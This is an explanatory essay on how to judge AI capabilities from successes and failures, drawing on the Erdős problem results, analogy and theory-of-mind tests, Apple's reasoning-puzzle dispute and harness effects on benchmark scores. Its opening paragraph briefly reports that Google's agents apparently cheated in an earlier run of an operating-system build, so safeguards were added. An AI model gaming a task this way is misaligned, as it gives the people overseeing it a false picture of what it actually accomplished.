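A demonstration by Google in May 2026 raised several of these problems. It announced that a team of AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks over many steps, had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Google disclosed halfway through its announcement that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. It did not say how many attempts went into writing the prompt, or whether people had to restart agents or approve anything during the final run. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, so Google added safeguards and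 started again. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, so there is plenty of public code to copy, but Google reported no check for copying and did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for publishing the cost, and they accept that the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. Supporting the more exciting conclusion, that AI can now build complex software cheaply, would require the details that Google left out.

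Some of the same researchers defend tests of this kind. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a system can do in real use, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically. They recommend adding long, messy, real-world tasks. These can be too expensive to run hundreds of times, so one run may be the best evidence available. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that such tests need better reporting standards and more independent evaluators.

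Unreported failures are a particular problem in mathematics, where a model can attempt hundreds of problems and its developer can announce only the few it solved. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science by its model Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. If the ten proofs are correct, they show that Astra can produce such results, however many other problems it failed to solve. But a model that solved ten problems out of twelve would be far more reliable than one that solved ten out of ten thousand.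 Mossel adds that claims about how much a model helped also need a comparison with what the same researchers could have achieved without it.

The last explanation is that somebody checked the result badly and it was not a success. The proof may contain a gap, or it may prove something slightly easier than the original problem. The checker may also wrongly believe that the problem was unsolved, as happened at OpenAI in October 2025.

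### Ten problems that others had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and records which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, claimed on this basis that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

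Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologised.

GPT-5 had succeeded ten times, but at a different task from the one Weil described. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the best explanation of its output was that it had searched for papers, not attempted a proof. The results were therefore evidence that it could search the literature, which Bloom called "already useful and impressive enough".

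The episode doesn't count against later claims that have better evidence. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August 2026, Bloom called them "big news" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), although none had been peer reviewed.

### Two problems out of 68

In its article about those ten results, eWeek called for a set of open problems that researchers would choose in advance, so that every failure would count. On 1 September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published such a set, called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose 68 problems from the 652 that were still open on his website in August, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it.

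*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports results for five models. Each made one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The other four (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Astra also solved a third problem during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405.

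One of the two solutions concerned networks in which the points of every finite part can be coloured with two colours, so that linked points differ, after a few links are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of links to remove grew with the size of the part. Astra's proof shows that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough.

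The design of the test rules out most of the other explanations. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, and Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems before the run and reported every failure. No solution to any of the problems was known in August, so a model could hardly have memorised one. A solution could have been overlooked, as in the episode of October 2025, but that is less likely here because mathematicians have studied most of these problems closely for decades. This answers much of Mossel's worry about memorised discoveries without requiring a search of the training data.

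To prevent mistakes in checking, the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then accepted a proof only if it established exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, and used only Lean's standard axioms.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved problem 74, the one about colouring, in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. It made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

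These results refute several claims about what AI cannot do, but leave others standing:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No AI system can solve an important open problem in mathematics without human help." | Refuted | One correctly checked solution is enough. |
| "Astra cannot prove problem 548." | Refuted | It did so once in three attempts, though this doesn't show that it can do so reliably. |
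| "Astra never solves such a problem more than once." | Refuted | It solved problem 74 six times, using three distinct arguments. |
| "GPT-5.5 cannot solve any of the 68 problems." | Neither refuted nor proved | It failed on all of them, but had only one attempt at each. |
| "Astra cannot solve most of the 68 problems for $300 each." | Not refuted | It failed on 66, which supports the claim. |
| "AI cannot have a really new mathematical idea." | Unsettled | The solutions may combine known techniques, and experts have yet to study them fully. |

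The successes are weak evidence about the typical problem in the set. On the 61 problems that Astra attempted at least twice, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, and ten of those 14 were on problems 74 and 126. The average success rate of 7% describes hardly any of these problems, because Astra solved two of them every time and 56 of them never. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of the Erdős problems that were still open. A headline that an AI had settled it would be true and impressive, but a reader might reasonably infer from it that the AI could easily solve the rest.

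The cheapest solution of problem 74 cost $47, but all the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes breakthroughs by AI as "real but still fairly uncommon".

The 68 problems aren't typical of mathematics either. Bloom chose them partly because they seemed hard, so Astra might do much better on an average open problem. Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, and may have found some correct arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

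Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks a set of 68 problems, of which people or AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Each correct solution refutes the claim that its problem was out of reach. But the count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and after any number of attempts, so 17 out of 68 is not the success rate of any system.

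## Why might a model fail at something it is able to do?

Astra proved Erdős problem 548 in one attempt out of three, so its two failures don't show that it couldn't solve the problem. People also fail at things they can do. A fluent English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday", although she knows the past tense is "swam". Such slips fit a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, and performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a given occasion.

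Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare machines with humans need to distinguish performance from competence. English speakers lose track of a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. Someone who speaks only English also fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin, but because they don't know the language. An observer who sees only that the listener is confused can't tell whether the cause is limited memory or missing knowledge.

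Infants can also fail at a task for reasons other than ignorance, so psychologists have learned to look for other ways to test what infants know. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers put on a puppet show in which an object floats in the air, babies stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall.

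Because the word "knowledge" may seem to assume too much about a machine, Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair if nothing outside the ability being tested causes the system to fail. Such outside causes are called auxiliary factors. Exam nerves are an example, since a nervous student may fail although she knows the material. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to suspect that a model has succeeded without the ability being tested, as a student might by cheating, but rarely ask whether a model has failed despite having it.

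### Tests that demand something extra

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to grammar. She could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", ask which is better English, and tell it to answer 1 or 2. The model then has to distinguish the sentences, interpret the question, and connect its judgement to a number. She could instead leave out the question. A language model gives every string of text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it, so she can check whether the correct sentence gets the higher probability.

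Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared these two methods on grammar and on predicting the last word of a passage. On two kinds of reasoning problem, they also compared having models write an answer with having them choose one from a list. In all four areas, models scored lower in the more demanding format. The gap was largest for small models and those with less training, so a demanding test may exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one.

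Hu and Frank distinguish extra demands from greater difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into stories adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf suggest two checks. A demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The demand to answer questions about sentences passes both checks when that ability is sensitivity to grammar. It would fail the second if the researcher were testing whether the model could explain grammar to a pupil.

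Less demanding formats also have problems. Hu and Frank acknowledge that a list of options may contain accidental clues. They also cite an experiment in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

A restricted set of answers can make a machine look stranger than it is. Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. But they have to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no way to indicate that the picture only resembles a crossword. Firestone reports that when he and his colleague Zhou showed people such patterns and made them choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

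Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair because the two receive different help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with nested clauses. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen noticed in reply that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

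### Was it the analogy or the counting?

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve analogies about as well as people. In a typical puzzle, "abc" becomes "abe", and the solver has to work out that "mno" becomes "mnq". Critics who suspected that the models had seen similar puzzles in training made up new ones. Damian Hodel and Jevin West changed the order of the alphabet in *Response* (2023), and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell later did the same.

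One of these alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. A puzzle using it might change "x y l k" to "x y l w", because w comes after k. By the same rule, "f z t n" should become "f z t j". The models did much worse on such puzzles than on the familiar alphabet. The critics concluded that the earlier success had depended on similarity to the training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed another explanation for failures on puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. Solving these puzzles requires counting to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. The models might therefore have identified the analogy but miscounted the letters' positions.

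GPT-4 did about as well as human participants on 120 letter analogy problems when it could write and run code, but significantly worse than they did without code. It used the code to look up the positions of letters, without anyone telling it to, and worked out the rule of each analogy itself.

The result supports the excuse that counting was to blame, but the two versions of the test differed in more than the code. In the version without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer, with no explanation. In the version with code, GPT-4 could write out its reasoning, and usually did. When it declined to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, the researchers repeated the request until it answered. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra writing. Letting GPT-4 explain itself in both versions would have better tested whether counting caused the failures.

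Another way to test the excuse is to measure the auxiliary skill separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this by giving models a scrambled alphabet and asking which letter came after a given one. If a model can answer that but still can't solve the analogies, difficulty finding the next letter doesn't fully explain its failure. This check doesn't fully cover puzzles where the letter moves two places, because those need a further step.

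### Too little computation, or two methods at once

A model can also fail because it has too little computation for the task, even if the test demands nothing extra. Millière and Rathkopf compare a chatbot that has to answer immediately to a student doing a sum in her head, and a chatbot that can write intermediate steps to a student with pen and paper. There is some mathematical support for this comparison. The transformer, the design behind most language models, makes one pass through a fixed sequence of operations for each token it produces, and Merrill and Sabharwal have shown that many problems with sequential steps can't be solved in a single pass. Writing intermediate steps gives the model more passes, one for each token.

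Extra computation can help a model get the right answer even if it doesn't write out its reasoning. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that repeats part of its internal processing before producing each word, and the user chooses how many times. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars" for the blank, but with more repetitions, and no other change, it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks". More computation doesn't always help, though. Larni and colleagues found that a reasoning mode made a model worse at recognising palindromes.

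Millière and Rathkopf's remaining auxiliary factor is interference inside the model. They cite experiments on small models that learned to add the way a clock does, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. The models first memorised the sums they saw in training. They then developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with it for a while, so the models still did badly on sums they hadn't seen. Their scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. The small models that Datta and colleagues found suppressing correct letter counts may be another example.

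Critics could reply that an ability that breaks down so easily is just a fragile one. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method from the process that interferes with it, which shows that the method exists and works. This is convincing where somebody has isolated the method, but researchers can seldom do so in the large commercial chatbots that most people argue about. Even a clear demonstration wouldn't help a user who needs correct sums while something else overrides the method.

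### GPT-3 and the eyes of the sun

In 2020 OpenAI let a limited group of people try its language model GPT-3. One of them, the software engineer Kevin Lacker, published his conversations with it as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it said it did.

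GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and wasn't yet a chatbot, so anyone who wanted answers had to start with sample questions and answers. Lacker used the five samples that OpenAI recommended. They were sensible questions with straight answers, so the most natural continuation was another straight answer. Lacker himself warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically.

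Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, soon showed that GPT-3 could identify nonsensical questions. His prompt introduced a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense. Arram Sabeti then extended the prompt and reported his tests in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With the extended prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsensical questions, including how much red weighs and how many kidneys a pencil has. It failed to reject a question about how to calculate the volume of a square.

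Sabeti also checked whether GPT-3 would still answer sensible questions, and it accepted 29 out of 36. At first it had rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both sample questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, and GPT-3 then answered correctly. But when he rewrote the nonsensical samples as similar questions that made sense, GPT-3 rejected six out of eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" He didn't count these eight among the 36.

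The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and couldn't really recognise nonsense. He tested a later version of the prompt, to which he had added examples and the option of replying "I don't know". GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to two odd but meaningful questions: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but wasn't reliable, and he noted that his sample was very small.

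Lacker's examples didn't show that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense, since another prompt brought out some of that ability. But the successes with the new prompt were also easy to overrate. A program that replied "yo be real" to everything would catch all the nonsense, so we could only tell how well GPT-3 distinguished the two by looking at its replies to sensible questions.

### What can sampling prove?

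The episode helped to inspire a slogan that the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) posted on Twitter on 17 July 2020, reminding users of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling here means getting a model to produce answers. In *GPT 3*, a long page about his experiments, Gwern argues that the failures people show off are often their own fault, because they wrote a poor prompt or chose bad settings. In his view, it matters "whether any prompt works", not whether a particular one does. He compares GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test, who can easily fail on purpose but is very unlikely to get a top score by accident.

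The slogan is right about absence, because nobody can try every prompt to prove that none works. But if skilled people have tried hundreds of varied prompts without success, it is reasonable to believe that the model lacks the ability, even without proof. Gwern says he eventually found a working prompt in the overwhelming majority of cases, which implies that in some cases he didn't.

A correct answer doesn't always show that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin's model, which replied "57" when instructed to, would pass a test that requires only that some prompt works. Success is better evidence of an ability if the prompt doesn't give away the answer and the model also succeeds on new questions.

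### Answers that never come out

A model may contain information that it practically never expresses, even when asked the same question a thousand times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for this hidden knowledge in three small models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book or which company made a particular vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer wasn't among the samples, they added it.

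They then measured how well each model could rank the answers. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. The model's score for that question, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer comes out higher:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

The ranking can use what is observable from outside the model, such as the probability that the model will produce each answer, or the probability that it will reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also use the model's internal processing. Gekhman and colleagues did this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct. They trained the probe on other facts so that it couldn't learn the answers to the test questions.

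In one example, Gemma had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The list had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's probabilities of producing each answer favoured "BMW" and ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. The probe ranked it higher in all eight.

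Across the three models, the internal ranking scored on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best external one, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in any of its 1,000 samples.

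Whether such a model knows the answer depends on what "knowing" means. Gekhman and colleagues compare its condition to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A person in that state can often recognise the word when she hears it, and it would be odd to say that she never learned it, but she can't say what it is. If ability means reliable success, a model that gives a wrong answer 1,000 times can't answer the question with that prompt, whatever a probe detects inside it. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, and another might have worked better. They also studied only models of modest size, because their method requires so much computation.

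The finding still helps explain failures. A model that lacks the information needs more training data or a way to look things up, while a better method of producing answers might help a model that has the information but doesn't state it. Picking the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the models had produced the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues had to add by hand.

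### Can every failure be excused?

Because so many other factors can cause a failure, someone determined to defend a model can always find an excuse, such as that the prompt was poor, the budget was too small, or the model had the knowledge but didn't show it. If no failure could count against an ability, claims about abilities would be empty.

Philosophers call the general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists also need other assumptions, such as those about their instruments, to predict what they will observe. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all our beliefs about the world, and held that people can continue to hold any statement true if they change enough of their other beliefs.

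In the case of a model, let H be the claim that it has a certain ability. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions that it received a clear question, had enough tokens to answer, and so on. Together they predict a success, O:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

If the model fails, the prediction that it would succeed is false, so at least one of the statements that imply the prediction is false. Logic doesn't determine which one. A failure therefore refutes "the model never gets a sum wrong", which is about performance, but not "the model can add", which predicts nothing until somebody specifies the conditions.

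Scientists often face this problem, and they often resolve it. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Some attributed this to an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those calculations, later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and the oddity remained unexplained until Newton's theory was replaced.

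Both of Le Verrier's excuses were legitimate when he proposed them, because he named a cause and predicted what astronomers would see if it was real. Anyone who excuses a model's failure should likewise name the factor that caused it and predict that the model will succeed without that factor. Until someone removes the factor and tests the model again, the excuse and the claim that the model lacks the ability are both only hypotheses.

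The test must also be fair. Removing the obstacle must not give the model the answer, and ideally nothing else should change at the same time. The experiment in which GPT-4 could use code was weak because other things changed too. A tester who tries a hundred prompts and finds one that works should also confirm the result on new questions, since that prompt may have worked by luck.

A reasonable excuse for a failure can turn out to be wrong when tested. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tract can't form the sounds of English. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language, which doesn't require speech. Firestone reports that Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This result made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability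 to learn a human language.

### Apple's puzzles

In a 2025 argument about reasoning models, one excuse for a set of failures proved much stronger than another excuse for the same failures. That June, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that write out long chains of reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger step by step.

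One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The others involved jumping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

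Models without a reasoning mode did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the drop to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models have fundamental limits in their ability to reason.

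Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the model Claude Opus credited as a co-author. It argued that the models had to list every move, and that the lists for large towers were too long for the output limit. It also argued that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people had no solution, yet the test had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

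Some of the river-crossing puzzles are mathematically impossible to solve, so no experiment was needed to excuse the failures on them. But this didn't excuse every failure, because Shojaee and colleagues had reported that Claude also failed the puzzle with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Output limits could explain why models fail to list every move for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, but they probably don't explain the failures at ten disks. If each move takes about ten tokens, the list for 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000, while the list for ten would need only about 10,000. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude's first wrong move with ten disks often came around move 100, long before it could have run out of space. A model might still stop early because the full list is long and repetitive, but that explanation needs its own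 test.

Lawsen's reply reported a small trial in which models did well at writing a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This shows that the models could state the method, but they may have remembered it, since many textbooks include such programs. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake.

Other researchers then repeated parts of the experiment. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that they never had to write the whole list of moves at once. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) reported that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty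 if they could run code and keep notes.

The excuse about unsolvable puzzles was valid, but the one about output limits explained only part of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The remaining failures are evidence that the models of 2025 tended to make errors in long sequences of exact steps. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves without notes, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason.

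### One model, two scores

The harness around a model can matter as much as the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

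Astra's score rose to nearly 100% when somebody gave it a better way of keeping what it had already learned about a game. This suggests that it had scored lower because it lost track of that information. A sceptic who saw only the lower score might have said that Astra couldn't solve more than a third of what the test requires, but the higher score makes that hard to defend.

How much credit the model deserves depends on what the harness did. Managing context is like giving a student paper for notes, as long as it would help equally with other long tasks. If the harness's designers had built in hints about how this type of game works, it would be closer to the software that puts the right sum into the prompt. Trying the same harness on new and quite different tasks would be a good way to find out which kind of help it gives.

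A model can't play a game without some harness, so both scores describe Astra combined with a harness. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which makes sense because they all faced the same conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be misleading. The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can solve these games under any suitable conditions. A company that plans to use Astra in its own software can't rely on either figure unless its harness resembles one of the two tested.

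## When does one failure show that the ability was missing?

Suppose a machine answers 100 multiplication questions correctly, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its success rate is just over 99%, but few people would say it has learned to multiply. The psychologist Tomer Ullman uses this example in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) to argue that outlying failures should outweigh average success rates when people judge whether a machine has an ability.

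### Why a hundred successes can count for so little

The machine may have succeeded because it has a general method of multiplying, or because it has memorised a table of small products. Both explanations predict that it will get 3 × 7 right, so a correct answer doesn't favour either one, and ninety-nine more correct answers on small products don't help. The explanations make different predictions only about products that aren't in the table, such as 213 × 261.

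Suppose the two explanations, a general method and a memorised table, start out equally likely. Suppose also that a machine with a general method would get a product of this size right 90% of the time, and that a machine with only the table never would. The failure then has a probability of 10% under the first explanation and 100% under the second, so memorisation becomes ten times as likely as a general method.

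But suppose the machine has to answer at once, without any intermediate working, and even a machine with a general method would then fail 70% of the time. The failure raises the odds of memorisation over a general method by a factor of only about 1.4. One failure is strong evidence against an ability only if a system with the ability would almost certainly have passed.

The wrong answer can also be informative. The correct product is 55,593. A machine that answers 55,493 may well have used a sound method and got one digit wrong, but a slip like that is a poor explanation for an answer of 21. Ullman presumably wrote "completely fails" in order to exclude such slips.

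### Three premises

The argument from a single failure has three premises:

1. A system that has the ability will pass any trivial variant of a task it has passed.
2. This task is a trivial variant of one that the model has passed.
3. The model failed this task.

It follows that the model lacks the ability. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

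This argument is harder to answer than one from an isolated failure. A model that fails one task may have misread the format or run out of tokens. If it earlier passed a nearly identical task in the same format and with the same limits, that success serves as a control and makes those explanations much less plausible, because they would have applied to the earlier task too.

The multiplication example is weakest at the second premise. Working out 213 × 261 by the usual method takes nine single-digit products and several additions, while 3 × 7 takes one product. Many people who know the method would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. A fairer test would pair 3 × 7 with 7 × 3, which is no harder. A machine that reliably answered one and reliably failed the other could hardly have a general method of multiplying.

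### The transparent bag

Ullman devised the example for a dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. He had given them stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children.

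In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of continuing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It also gave "popcorn" 100% when the text described what Sam saw after opening the bag, so it had not mixed up the contents. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look in the basket.

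Ullman altered these two stories in eight ways that he thought shouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. In each case GPT-3.5 gave the wrong continuation a high probability when the text asked what the character believed:

| Story | Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent. | Chocolate, 95% |
| Bag | Sam can't read. | Chocolate, 98% |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes him. | Chocolate, 97% |
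| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself. | Chocolate, 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent. | First container, 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room. | First container, 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to tell him that he will move the cat. | First container, 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat. | First container, 99% |

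Ullman recorded the probabilities instead of relying on one answer drawn at random, so these errors weren't an accident of sampling. GPT-3.5 kept giving the answer that would have been right in the original story, which suggests that it had learned how such stories usually end. The error on the last alteration is especially damaging because that change adds almost nothing to the story. Mark should think the cat is in the box because he put it there.

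The third premise still needs care, because whether GPT-3.5 failed depended partly on the wording of the question. In the story with the transparent bag, Ullman also had the model complete a passage in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating ___. This time the correct answer, "popcorn", was ahead by 58% to 36%.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for this question. Ullman traced the mistake to an extra space before the sentence "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more likely answer, at 53%. His correction doesn't affect the 95% for what Sam believed, but it shows that a wrong answer to a single version of a question can depend on something as irrelevant as a space. A critic who had seen only the double-spaced version would have reported a failure that doesn't occur with normal spacing.

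### A larger test and a strict rule

Eight stories written by one sceptic are a small sample. Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. They applied alterations like Ullman's to many of Kosinski's stories and tested several models on them. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the unaltered stories correctly, but for two kinds of alteration it answered none correctly.

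Shapira and colleagues concluded from this that failing a single task is enough to show that a model has no general theory of mind.

Kosinski meanwhile produced a better test. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. Success on new stories is stronger evidence against memorisation of particular texts than against familiarity with the usual plot, because a new story can have the same plot.

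### Would a person pass?

The first premise is that anyone with the ability passes every trivial variant. Neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues checked this by giving the altered stories to people. They assumed people would find the stories easy.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested both people and models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Both scored almost perfectly on the ordinary false-belief stories. On the altered stories, GPT models did as badly as earlier studies had found, but 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Failing one variant therefore doesn't show that someone has no theory of mind, since these people have one.

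Children show similar results. Five- and six-year-olds pass the usual test with two containers about 65% and 75% of the time, respectively, according to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, but they did worse with four containers. Some of that drop is due to guessing, which succeeds half the time with two containers and only a quarter with four. But the researchers had no doubt that children of this age understand false beliefs, since the children did much better than chance.

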